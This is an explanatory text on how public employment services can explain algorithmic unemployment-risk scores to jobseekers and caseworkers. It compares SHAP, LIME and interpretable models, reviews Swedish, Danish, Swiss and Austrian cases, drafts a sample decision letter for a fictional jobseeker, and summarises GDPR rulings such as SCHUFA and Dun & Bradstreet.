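To explain Nadia's score, the software starts with the reference record and replaces its values with hers, one feature at a time. After each replacement, it runs the model and records how much the score changed. The change depends on which features the software has already replaced, so it goes through every possible order and calculates the average change for each feature. Four features have 24 possible orders, but 57 have far too many to try, so the software either uses a sample of orders or, if the model consists of decision trees, uses TreeSHAP, a faster procedure that calculates the averages from the structure of the trees.

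The contributions then add up to the whole difference, even in percentage points. The table shows both versions for Nadia.

| Feature | SHAP value in log-odds | SHAP value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Age 52 | +0.60 | +11.4 |
| Insured income of 6,800 francs | +0.20 | +3.8 |
| "No written German" on file | +0.40 | +7.6 |
| Experience in the jobs sought | −0.30 | −5.7 |
| Difference from the reference record | +0.90 | +17.2 |

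Apart from rounding, the figures in the right-hand column add up to the rise in Nadia's risk from 18.2% to 35.4%. They are easy to misread, even though they look like the simple list a jobseeker would want. Removing the language entry would lower her risk by 8.5 points, to 26.9%, not by 7.6 points. The 7.6 is an average that includes steps where other details, such as Nadia's age, had not yet been added to the calculation.

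The SHAP values in log-odds are the same as the model's own contributions. SHAP reproduces an additive model exactly if the model has no pair terms and the software works in log-odds, calculates the averages in full, and uses the model's reference for features it has not yet set to the person's values. If the software fills in those features from a sample of jobseekers, a quarter of whom have no written German, the language entry is +0.30 instead of +0.40. If the model has a pair term, SHAP divides it between the two features, so a reader can't see that the combination mattered.

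Another version fills in the missing values from people who resemble Nadia in the features already replaced. This avoids impossible records, such as a 20-year-old who has paid into insurance for thirty years. But it can give a contribution to a feature the model does not use, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. A jobseeker might then dispute an entry that had no effect on the score.

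### When the methods disagree

SHAP and LIME can give different answers even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose the risk in a black-box model rises steeply with age until 50 and then levels off. If LIME gives most weight to copies very similar to Nadia's record, age will get a small contribution, because being 50 or 54 instead of 52 makes hardly any difference. SHAP compares her with a 40-year-old and gives age a large contribution. A caseworker who sees only one of the two lists will not know which comparison it is based on. According to research by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Berman, post-hoc methods often disagree about which factors are most important.

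The methods can also agree closely. Räz mentions a 2024 study by Dossche and colleagues of what post-hoc explanations can add to a random forest at the Flemish employment service. The model predicts whether a jobseeker will find lasting work. The study compared TreeSHAP with a simpler method, TreeInterpreter, which follows the person's record down each tree, measures how the average prediction changes at every branch and assigns that change to the feature the branch uses. The two methods gave very similar results, but TreeInterpreter needed much less computing time, so an agency with many clients could use it to produce explanations on the spot.

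These results are more reassuring than agreement between two runs of LIME would be, because both methods use the model's actual trees instead of a simple copy of the model. But they apply to one kind of model, and a faithful contribution can still be hard to interpret. Jobseekers' behaviour on the Flemish agency's website was an important predictor, and served as a substitute for motivation and effort, which are hard to measure. A person who looks for work through former colleagues may rarely use the website. The explanation can correctly show that low online activity counted against them, but not that they made little effort.

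### What a black box gains in Switzerland

Post-hoc methods are worth using only if the black box predicts much better than a model that needs no such method. Räz compared five models by their AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

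The main black-box model was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Räz's version had 500 trees with up to six levels of branches, too many for anyone to read. He trained the models on one year's records and tested them on the next year's. The figures for 2015 to 2018 come from the years he used to develop the models, and he set aside the 2019 records for a final test.

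| Model | AUC, 2015 to 2018 | AUC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.770 to 0.775 | 0.762 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.761 to 0.768 | 0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.744 to 0.752 | 0.759 |
| Gradient boosting (an older relative of XGBoost) | 0.767 to 0.772 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.749 to 0.757 | 0.744 |

In 2019, XGBoost put about 762 out of 1,000 such pairs in the right order, and logistic regression about 759. Few jobseekers would give up an exact explanation of their score for three more correct pairs in 1,000. All five models put roughly a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

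The 2019 figures are as favourable to logistic regression, the oldest and simplest model in the comparison, as to the explainable boosting machine, whose performance Räz emphasises. Logistic regression had been clearly behind in earlier years. Räz could not explain why it caught up, and a single test year does not prove that it would stay level. The black boxes' lead also varied from year to year. The random forest, which several agencies use, came last, but Räz took its settings from earlier work on the same data and did not tune it to this task, so it might do somewhat better with tuning.

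All the models' scores may be a little too high. The records do not always show when staff entered information, and they may have entered some of it after the outcome was clear. Räz expects this to affect all the models and so leave their ranking much the same.

He also tested how many features a model needs. He trained a boosting machine on the 2014 records, then removed the least important features five at a time. Dropping up to a third of them made little difference, and a model with only five features still had an AUC just below 0.74 on the 2015 records, compared with 0.768 for the full model. A jobseeker could check all five entries in a minute. But the model would not use anything else in the file, including facts that might have lowered that person's score, so shortening the explanation this way can leave some people worse off even when average accuracy barely changes.

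### Simple models in Sweden, Norway and Denmark

The Swedish agency compared simple models with its neural network. The network was right in 68% of cases, and a linear regression, which adds up weighted features as logistic regression does, was right in 66%. A small decision tree that divides jobseekers into groups, combined with six linear regressions, was right in 74%. An explanation based on this last model would state the person's group and then list how much each feature contributed to their score.

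Berman concludes that a simpler model could perform as well or better. The 66% is good evidence that it could perform about as well, since a loss of two percentage points is small. The 74% comes from a separate report on how the time since registration affects accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from handling that information better, which a new neural network could also do. The percentages also assume that each model can admit only the same limited number of people to the programme. Without that limit, Berman notes, the agency could get a higher accuracy by admitting everyone without using a model.

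Norway's labour and welfare administration (NAV) wants to replace the sorting algorithm it has used since 2018. NAV's *Profilering av arbeidssøkere* (2025) proposes a simple prediction model that uses only a person's stated reason for registering and their income history. In tests on past records, the proposed approach sorted people more accurately than the current algorithm. The report also recommends showing caseworkers the information behind each result. NAV's aim was not to outperform a black-box model, so its results are better evidence for using a few well-chosen features than for which type of model is best.

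Denmark used a decision tree small enough to print on a page or two. The version Berman describes had five variables. The model gave people who were not confident of finding a job an 83% risk, whatever else was on their record. For the others, it used age, previous employment and migration status to assign one of three probabilities. Berman argues that such a model is more or less self-explanatory, because anyone can follow the branches and see which answer would have led to a different result.

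An earlier version only partly supports this. STAR's *Vejledning til Profilafklaring for dagpengemodtagere* (2019), a guide from the Danish labour-market agency, prints the whole model as a table of nine rules with at most five conditions each. Anyone who meets all the conditions of one rule belongs to the risk group. One rule covers people who say that something makes it hard for them to get a job and who either expect to need more than six months to find work or do not know how long they will need.

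Other rules are easy to follow but hard to justify. One applies to people under 56 who expect a long job search, do not know whether anything makes it hard for them to find work, and spent less than 42.72% of the past five years on public support. It puts them in the risk group only if they received unemployment benefit for less than 2.88% of the past year, or about ten days. The guide does not explain why more time on benefits should mean a lower risk. The software presumably produced this split because it matched the training data, which was the only requirement.

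Two further rules use the jobseeker's origin. The Danish Institute for Human Rights (Institut for Menneskerettigheder) complained about this to the country's Board of Equal Treatment. Its complaint, *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), also argued that caseworkers might find it hard to understand exactly why the tool had assessed someone in a certain way, and that jobseekers might find it hard to challenge the result. Jobseekers did not get to see the rule that applied to them, even though the model had only nine. Those in the risk group got a message saying that some people who had given the same answers, or resembled them in other ways, had taken a little longer to find a new job. They could open a list of their answers and background data, but would have had to work out for themselves why they had been placed in the group.

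The Danish government decided to close the statistical part of the tool in 2022. According to Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022), a letter from the employment minister, caseworkers mainly used jobseekers' questionnaire answers and paid less attention to the risk assessment. The model was one of the most readable in Europe, but that was not enough to make its results useful to caseworkers.

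### Choosing between the two approaches

Rudin argues for interpretable models because their explanations are faithful to the model, and the argument is convincing for decisions like Nadia's. If she has to attend a programme because of her score, she needs the actual reasons for that score. A list from LIME may leave out the language entry or rank it too low, and she would have no way of noticing. An agency that wants to use a black box should first use its own records to show that the gain is larger than the one in Switzerland.

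*Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* (Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used records of 3.5 million people from the Portuguese employment service. Because the agency could support only a limited number of people, the researchers measured how many of the 10% with the highest scores became long-term unemployed. XGBoost was consistently better than logistic regression, which was better than a random forest. They argue that a simple model can harm the people it misclassifies, so an agency that chooses one for transparency may hurt those it wanted to protect.

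They also found that a model that is interpretable in theory may not help in practice. Some Portuguese counsellors did not understand the existing risk report and ignored it. The researchers therefore designed a screen that shows the score, its history and a personal list of factors from SHAP, with those raising the risk in red and those lowering it in green. This supports designing the display carefully, but it is not a reason to use a black-box model, because the same screen could show the contributions of a logistic regression. The researchers do not report testing whether counsellors understood the new screen better.

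Post-hoc methods are useful where an agency has a black box and cannot replace it quickly. Developers can use them to find suspicious features, and can run several methods to see whether the results hold. For a single jobseeker, the agency can often use a more direct test by changing one entry in the record and running the model again. The result is exact for that change, whatever the type of model, and Berman considers the test technically trivial to offer. The agency could tell Nadia that her risk is 27% with written German on file, without dividing the score among her features.

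### What to show each side

The full list of Nadia's recorded values should also show the contribution of each one, the reference and the threshold. Log-odds are unfamiliar to most people, but the agency can turn them into points by multiplying them by ten. Her contributions are then +6 for age, +2 for income, +4 for the language entry and −3 for experience, and they still add up. Beside each entry she could dispute, the agency should show the risk the model would give if that entry changed. If the agency gives her a list of percentage points from SHAP, it should warn her that the numbers are averages.

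If the agency uses a black-box model, it can still give the jobseeker her recorded values and the results of running the model again. It should describe a ranking from LIME or SHAP as an estimate of what affected the score, not as the calculation itself.

The short list for Nadia's caseworker should include the largest contributions in each direction and a line for the rest. It should also show how far the score is from the threshold, because a caseworker may judge a case at 35% differently from one at 80%. The curves are more useful to the caseworker than to Nadia. The caseworker can see from the income curve that risk rises with income at 6,800 francs, and that the same explanation would be wrong for a client who earned 5,000. The curve describes a pattern among past jobseekers and doesn't show whether asking for a lower salary would help Nadia find work.

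## Writing down the reasons for a decision

Nadia's contributions explain why her score is 35%, but not why someone with a score of 35% has to attend a programme. That requirement comes from the agency's 30% rule, so the decision letter needs to include the rule as well as the score. The Swedish employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, left its rule out of the letters it sent about the Prepare and Match programme. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman compares the wording of those letters with how the agency actually made its decisions.

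### The Swedish rule

Prepare and Match started in 2020 and went nationwide in 2021. Participants choose an independent provider for guidance or training. IFAU (2024), the Swedish institute that evaluates labour-market policy, describes the original target group as jobseekers with a medium need for support. The agency expected people with good prospects to look for work mostly on their own.

Until April 2023, the agency's software sorted jobseekers by p, the neural network's estimate of their chance of a job within six months, and d, the number of days they had been unemployed. It compared p with an upper and a lower threshold, both of which depended on d:

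- **Too near to the job market:** p was above the upper threshold.
- **Suitable for the programme:** p was between the two thresholds.
- **Too far away from the job market:** p was below the lower threshold.

A lower chance of a job (p) or a longer time out of work (d) always moved a person towards "too far away". Two people with the same 40% chance of a job could therefore end up in different groups if one had been out of work for two weeks and the other for two years.

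The agency, not the network, set the thresholds. It aimed to reach the people most likely to find work through the programme while keeping to enrolment targets that depended on its budget, and it adjusted the thresholds from time to time. According to Arbetsförmedlingen (2023), changes to the entry criteria, made partly because of the pandemic, let in more people with low estimated chances. People who were "too far away" missed out partly because of the budget and the way the agency pays providers. It pays mainly for results, so it wants participants who have some prospect of finding work or starting a course.

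For some people, the outcome also depended on chance. IFAU reports that the agency assigned some jobseekers to the programme at random, so that researchers could compare them with similar people who got the usual support. If a person was not selected in this way, their file would contain nothing to explain why someone with the same prospects got a place.

### What the letters contained

The caseworker met the jobseeker to discuss the programme, and the agency then sent its decision by letter. People who were refused a place got written reasons only if they asked for them, although they had the most cause to want them. The software filled in the reasons from a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to change the text.

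Berman translates an example letter to a person who got a place. In it, the agency explains that it compared the person's information with statistics to assess how near they were to the job market. It promises "the best help from a supervisor" at one of the providers and lists the factors that mattered most "in your case", which were the length of unemployment, previous unemployment, city of residence and working time. The table compares the letter with the rule.

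| Part of the decision | What the agency did | What the letter contained |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimated the chance of a job within six months | A reference to statistics, but no figure |
| Length of unemployment | Combined it with the forecast | The first place on the list in every letter |
| Other facts about the person | Used them to estimate the chance of a job | The names of three factors, without values or direction |
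| Thresholds | Set them partly to meet enrolment targets | Nothing |
| Choice of programme | Did not calculate which programme would help most | A promise of the best help |
| Caseworker's role | Told caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases | "We", without separating staff from software |

A short list of factors can be enough if the reader can supply the missing step. When a doctor recommends a flu vaccination to an 80-year-old "due to your age", the patient understands that flu is more dangerous for old people. Similarly, a person who has been unemployed for a month can see why this makes them "near" to the job market. But Berman also describes a 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year and is found suitable. Both facts may point to a medium distance from the job market, or one may point to a short distance and the other to a long one. The reader may guess wrong and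 still feel that they have understood. They may even think "near" refers to geography, especially when their city is one of the listed factors.

The model gave no basis for promising the best help, because it estimated how much support a person needed but did not compare kinds of support. Later evidence does not back the promise either. Arbetsförmedlingen's *Matchningstjänster* (2026) summarises an evaluation in which the providers' work had as little effect on earnings and lasting employment as the agency's own support.

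### A reason that pointed the other way

The list could also misstate the reasons for a decision. In an example from Berman, a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks has an estimated 40% chance of a job, and the software puts them in the "too near" group. Their age lowered the estimate considerably, so LIME, the method that ranks the factors, ranks age highly and the letter lists it, even though age counted against putting them in that group.

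The short spell of unemployment put the jobseeker in the "too near" group, in spite of their age. Their estimated chance of 40% was above the upper threshold for someone two weeks out of work, and it would have been higher still if age had not counted against them. A reader would wrongly conclude that the agency considers them near to the job market partly because they are 50.

The mistake arises because LIME ranks the factors behind the person's estimated chance of finding a job, but the letter presents them as reasons for the whole decision. Even an accurate ranking would have this fault, because it would not show the direction of age's effect. Berman suggests explaining that the person's age increases their distance from the job market, but that their short time unemployed suggests the distance is small. The agency could have written this without changing its model.

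Because of this error, a 50-year-old who wants a place might argue that age makes it harder to find work, and the caseworker could reply that the model has already taken this into account. The letter gives the jobseeker no reason to ask how long they would have to be unemployed before the answer changed, even though that was what mattered.

### What changed in 2023

Arbetsförmedlingen introduced a revised programme and a new model in April 2023, after several reviews found that the tool could be improved. The agency says the new model includes how long a person has been registered and estimates their chance of finding a job without help from programmes. The agency no longer has to combine a separate estimate with the length of unemployment, which removes one cause of the confusion in the old letters. Berman recommends the same simplification in a study of the first version.

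The referral limits and the three groups remain. People who are suitable for the programme still go into level A, B or C, which affects how much the agency pays the provider. Since 2023, the level has also affected how much time the participant gets. The provider must offer a meeting every two weeks, lasting 45 minutes at level B and an hour at level C, compared with 30 minutes for everyone under the old programme. A letter about a place should therefore state the level and what it entitles the person to.

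Caseworkers now decide based on their own overall assessment, whatever the tool recommends. Under the old rules, a caseworker who wanted to overturn a refusal had to contact a special working group, which rarely allowed exceptions. If a caseworker now departs from the recommendation, a list of the model's factors does not explain the decision, so the caseworker has to write down their own reasons.

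Arbetsförmedlingen's web page for jobseekers, *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, lists 19 types of data and explains that a long registration counts as being further from the job market. This is better than a list with no explanation, but the page does not explain the other 18 types or mention thresholds.

A new model can also change a decision when nothing about the person has changed. Arbetsförmedlingen reports that the old tool overestimated the job chances of some women born abroad, and that the new one rates them as too far from the job market for the programme. If one of these women applied again, she would need to know that the agency had replaced its model, because a letter listing her age and education would not explain why the answer had changed.

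### Facts, rule and conclusion

Berman contrasts these letters with an example from the guidelines of the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which pays disability benefits. To get half compensation, a person must have lost at least half of their capacity for work. The person in the example has worked 24 hours a week, more than half-time, for more than three months. The agency concludes that their capacity has improved and reduces the benefit to a quarter.

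The recipient can dispute each step without knowing anything about the agency's computer systems. They can show that the hours are wrong, or argue that they managed the work only by damaging their health. They can also work out that the benefit would have stayed the same if they had worked half-time or less.

A decision based on a risk score needs one more step of reasoning, because Nadia's facts lead to a forecast and the rule applies to that forecast. The forecast also supports the decision less strongly than the hours worked do in the disability case. At 35%, Nadia is more likely than not to avoid long-term unemployment, so the agency can't justify the programme by saying she will probably be out of work for a year. It can only tell her that everyone at or above 30% must attend, and explain why it chose that figure.

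Berman proposes several new wordings. The first explains that a statistical tool and the agency's current enrolment criteria place people in one of three categories, gives the person's category, and has the caseworker add that they agree. It omits the individual factors because LIME's ranking is unreliable. This wording is more honest than the original, but it would not help a jobseeker discover that the agency had recorded the wrong postcode. Another version tells jobseekers that their need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the programme is for people between 3 and 7, so they can see how close they are to a different result.

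A decision by the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO), who supervises public authorities, supports including the facts. JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får allvarligt kritik* (2026) states that the reasons for a decision must include the rules the authority applied and the circumstances that decided the case. In this case, the agency had withdrawn a man's place on a different programme. The reasons did not fit into the agency's software, so the decision contained only the words "sent separately". The letter came back undelivered, and the man found out a month later, after contacting the agency himself. A copy of the decision also went to his digital mailbox, but without the separate document giving the reasons.

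The agency's systems cap written reasons at 400 to 2,000 characters, depending on the system. The Ombudsman could see no legitimate purpose in these limits and severely criticised the agency. An agency that wants to explain its decisions properly may have to change its forms to allow longer reasons before it changes its model.

### A letter to Nadia

A letter about a score has to cover the following points:

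- what the person must do or will receive, and when
- the rule, including the threshold and who chose it
- the score, what it predicts and over what period
- the recorded facts behind it, with their values and direction
- an example of a correction that would change the decision
- what the caseworker could and could not decide
- what to do if something is wrong, and by what date

Nadia's letter could read:

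> You must attend a job-search programme that starts on 9 March.
>
> Everyone with a risk score of 30% or more must attend. Your score is 35%. The agency's management chose the 30% limit to match the number of places.
>
> The score is a forecast from a statistical model. Out of 100 people with your score, about 35 receive unemployment benefit in every one of their first 12 months out of work, and about 65 do not. The score does not measure your ability or effort.
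>
> The model used these facts from your file:
>
> - You are 52, which raised your score.
> - You earned 6,800 francs a month, which raised it a little.
> - You cannot write German, which raised it.
> - You have experience in the jobs you want, which lowered it.
>
> We compared you with a 40-year-old who earned 6,000 francs a month, can write German and has no experience in the jobs they want.
>
> Please check these facts, because a mistake could change the decision. For example, if you can write German, your score is 27% and you do not have to attend. Please call me by 2 March if anything is wrong. I may ask you for proof, such as a certificate or a short writing test. If your corrected score is below 30%, I will cancel this decision.
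>
> I cannot make exceptions to the 30% rule, but you can choose a course from the enclosed list. If you still think the decision is wrong, the enclosed sheet explains how to ask for a review.

This text is under 1,500 characters, the current limit in one of the Swedish agency's systems. Until 2024 the limit there was 400, which would have cut the text off in the third paragraph, before the list of facts.

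The letter states whether each fact raised or lowered Nadia's score but leaves out the points from her full list (+6 for age, for example), because a reader who sees "+6" beside "35%" will probably take it for six percentage points. The points belong on an enclosed sheet. A real model may use 57 features. In that case, the letter should include the facts that could plausibly be wrong and would change the decision if corrected, along with the other facts that had the largest effects on the score. The rest can go on the sheet, as long as the agency sends both together.

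If the agency leaves out the sentence about written German, people with a wrong entry will not know that the entry matters. Some officials may worry that the sentence invites people to lie, but the agency can ask for proof.

If the entry is correct, Nadia may have trouble reading a letter in German, so the agency should send her a translation or go through the letter with her. It should not treat her silence as agreement.

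### The caseworker's version

Nadia's caseworker needs a text before the meeting, while there is still time to check the file:

> Nadia's score is 35%, above the 30% threshold, so the programme is compulsory, with no exceptions. Without the entry "no written German", her score would be 27%, so this entry needs to be confirmed with her before the letter is sent. Her age raised the score most, and her experience lowered it. With an income of 6,000 francs, her score would still be 31%. The model has no information about her health, contacts or manner in interviews. The next step is to choose a course together.

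The letter opens with what Nadia has to do, whereas the note opens with how far her score is from the threshold and which entry to check. The note can leave out what the score predicts and whom the model compares people with, because the caseworker learned both in training. It includes the result for a lower income because Nadia may ask about it. It also lists factors the model doesn't use, so that the caseworker can ask her about them and consider them when they choose a course.

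If the caseworker asks Nadia about the language entry in the meeting and it turns out to be wrong, the agency doesn't have to send the letter. If the entry stands, the letter should still include the sentence about written German, because Nadia may have misunderstood the question or may find a certificate later.

The note should not become a second version of the decision. In another ruling on the Swedish agency, JO examined its practice of keeping two versions of the same decision. The agency promised that anyone who asked for a copy would get the version it had sent out. So the letter Nadia received has to contain the actual reasons, and the note must not contain a reason the letter leaves out.

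### Testing a draft

Berman analysed the Swedish letters without testing them on jobseekers, and recommends doing so through questionnaires and interviews. An agency could test a new letter this way in a few days, using a fictional case so that jobseekers don't have to discuss their own.

Each reader would get the letter and a one-page description of Nadia. Half would get a description with a planted error in the letter: it mentions that Nadia wrote reports in German for her last employer. Readers would then answer three questions in their own words:

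1. What decided that Nadia has to attend?
2. Is anything in the letter wrong?
3. What should she do next, and by when?

A good answer to the first question includes the 30% rule and her score of 35%. "They think she is too old" is wrong, even though her age raised the score. For the second question, the agency should count both the readers who miss the error and those who report one where there is none. The third tests whether readers can use the letter in practice, since spotting the error doesn't help a reader who misses the deadline.

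The old Swedish letter would fail the second question because it mentions "city of residence" without naming the city, so nobody reading it could notice that the agency had recorded the wrong one.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, recommend measuring both how well people understand and how well they think they understand. A reader who is confident but wrong may act on the mistake, and one who is right but unsure may not act at all. They also advise looking at each question separately instead of adding up the correct answers. For Nadia's letter, a good average could hide that hardly anyone found the planted error.

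The note for the caseworker needs a separate test. A caseworker could use it to explain the decision aloud to someone who has not read it, and that person could then answer the same three questions. The test should also record whether the caseworker asks about the language entry without being prompted.

### Understanding and trust

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which explanations that showed how a model worked helped people answer questions about it better, but could overwhelm them and make them feel they understood less. A later study in another field found the opposite. In other work, people without technical training preferred visual explanations but did better with written ones. An agency that lets jobseekers vote for their favourite design might therefore choose one that helps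 them less.

In Schmude and colleagues' study, 12 people worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups of three to five. They learned about the Austrian algorithm from 36 questions and answers, solved four tasks and decided whether the employment service should use the algorithm. Those who worked alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having someone to talk to. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against the system.

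The result suggests giving Nadia time to read the letter alone and then a chance to discuss it. This is only a suggestion, because the participants judged a system rather than a decision about themselves, and 12 people are too few to show how large the difference is.

Other experiments measure trust, including two that Berman cites. In a 2016 study by Kizilcec, students trusted an algorithm's grading more if they got an explanation with their grade. In a 2023 article, Grimmelikhuijsen found that openness about an algorithm affects how trustworthy people consider automated decisions. These findings matter to an agency that needs public support, but trust alone does not show whether a letter has served its purpose.

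A fluent letter can increase trust even if its reasons are wrong. The 50-year-old in Berman's example might find it convincing that the agency had considered their age. If the entry about Nadia's German is wrong, a good letter should make her trust the decision less and call the agency. A fall in complaints is also ambiguous, because people may have accepted correct decisions or been unable to find the mistakes.

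Trust is more informative if the agency measures it separately for the two halves of the test. Readers should trust the decision more when the letter matches Nadia's description than when it contains the planted error. If they trust both equally, the letter is not helping them tell a sound decision from a faulty one.

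## What the law requires a jobseeker to be told

Nadia's letter contains more information than most agencies send. In the European Union, how much of it she could legally demand depends on her country's rules for official decisions, on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and on the AI Act of 2024.

### The ordinary duty to give reasons

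Public authorities had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used risk scores. Section 32 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act requires a clarifying statement of reasons for any decision likely to affect someone's situation more than slightly. This section is the basis for the Ombudsman's test that the Swedish agency's reasons must include the rules and the decisive circumstances. German social law also requires officials to state the considerations behind discretionary decisions. They may leave out the reasons for automated or mass-produced decisions if the case doesn't call for them, but the person affected can demand them within a year.

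The duty applies whether or not a computer was involved. But its general wording does not clearly require an agency to explain where Nadia's 35% came from, so the agency could name that figure as the decisive circumstance and say nothing more. The duty also usually covers only formal decisions, and sorting a jobseeker into a group may not count as one.

French law goes further by requiring an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision, even if an official made the final choice. On request, the authority must also explain how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and how it weighted them in the person's case. This rule may not cover France Travail's selection of people for checks, because being selected is arguably not yet a decision and the law makes an exception where disclosure would hamper the detection of offences.

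### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law permits. An employment service will normally need such a law, which must provide safeguards, including jobseekers' right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

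The Court's SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023 made it much harder for an agency to argue that these requirements don't apply to it because its caseworkers sign every decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a customer a loan, the customer asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had taken the decision.

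The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The EU judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

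### The Austrian algorithm in court

The Austrian employment service, AMS, began work on its "labour market opportunities assistance system" (AMAS, from the German) in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for caseworkers from January 2021. The system used ten kinds of data, including gender, health impairments and care responsibilities, to estimate the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low chances. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could still use 90 to 95% of support measures but not the expensive specialised courses.

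In August 2020 the Austrian data-protection authority prohibited the use of AMAS from its planned start date unless AMS had found a suitable legal basis by then. The authority thought no existing law was specific enough to permit this kind of profiling, and that AMAS breached Article 22. Guidelines let caseworkers make the final decision, but they were internal, so nobody outside AMS could enforce them, and some caseworkers might rely on the score alone.

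The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 because caseworkers made the final decision. The authority had warned that short consultations would lead caseworkers to adopt the calculated value routinely. The court replied that this concerned how AMS supervised its staff, not whether the system was lawful.

The authority appealed to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which waited for the SCHUFA ruling and decided two weeks after it. The judges agreed with AMS that the employment service act described the agency's task and the permitted data clearly enough. But they overturned the lower court's ruling because of Article 22. They held that calculating the value was already an automated decision if it largely determined a person's group, even if a caseworker made the final decision. Training and instructions might show that caseworkers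 did not rely on AMAS exclusively, but AMAS could still be decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had made no findings about what else caseworkers considered or how much weight they gave it.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof extended the SCHUFA test to a single agency. The EU judges had been concerned about two companies that each hold only part of the information, which applies less to AMS because it holds both the model and the jobseeker's file. The Austrian court also found nothing in the employment service act that would permit AMAS as an automated decision, but it left open whether another legal basis existed. If AMAS counted as an automated decision under the test, AMS would therefore have had to find another legal basis or give up the system.

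On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, this time after examining how caseworkers were supposed to use the value. Caseworkers had to interview jobseekers before assessing their chances. They could see an explanation of the classification, ask a colleague in their office to check whether it was plausible, and correct it without the software overwriting their correction. AMS also monitored how often they made changes, and had ombudsmen for complaints. The court concluded that caseworkers' involvement was, in PPC Land's translation, "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

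The data-protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court saw no sign that this would happen at AMS with its guidelines and controls in place. But AMS had never made AMAS compulsory, so the court was relying more on these precautions than on evidence from years of everyday use.

After the ruling, the authority could bring only an extraordinary appeal, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. AMS had to delete all the AMAS data and the project has ended, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports, although Eurofound describes the decision as supporting the tool's continued use. In 2026, Austria has no such system, though the ruling sets out how an agency could use one lawfully.

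### What the explanation must contain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation must also say what it uses the data for and where it got any data the person did not supply. It normally has a month to reply. The right covers the entries in Nadia's file and her score, which is also personal data. The right applies no matter who made the decision.

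Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the agency to provide this information even if the jobseeker doesn't ask for it.

The EU Court of Justice explained what "meaningful" requires in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, would not explain the result properly, citing trade secrets.

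The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

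Nadia's letter comes close to this, because it shows which way each recorded fact moved her score and what a correction would change. Neither her table of log-odds nor the bare lists of factors in the old Swedish letters would be enough alone. It is doubtful that a ranking from LIME would be enough, because it does not describe the procedure the agency applied. Rerunning the real model with one entry changed avoids this problem.

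An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. An employment service that buys its model from a company therefore cannot simply refer jobseekers to the supplier's confidentiality clause.

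Article 15(1)(h) requires this information "at least" for automated decisions, so one could argue that the requirement should sometimes extend to other scores. Austrian courts have taken a narrow view. In a credit case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's rating in 2019. A lower court had thought it enough that the rating could have prevented him from paying by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed, because nobody had established that the rating had led to a particular decision with a real effect on him. Unlike Nadia, a jobseeker whose low score leaves her in the ordinary queue has no letter to point to as evidence of such a decision, and she may not know that anyone made one.

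### A caseworker who nearly always agrees

Nadia's case is straightforward because her caseworker cannot make exceptions to the 30% rule. The score determines the outcome, and the caseworker only passes it on. The agency may make such a decision only if the law permits it and provides the safeguards. If the law permits it, Nadia is entitled to the kind of explanation the Court described in Dun & Bradstreet.

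Marta's caseworker is free to depart from the recommendation. Suppose the caseworker follows the system's recommendations in 196 out of 200 cases. This resembles the banks' behaviour in SCHUFA, but a high rate of agreement does not prove that the score was decisive. A careful caseworker may read the file, interview Marta and form a view before looking at the score. If the model is any good, that view and the score will often match. A hurried caseworker who accepts the score without forming a view could have the same rate of agreement.

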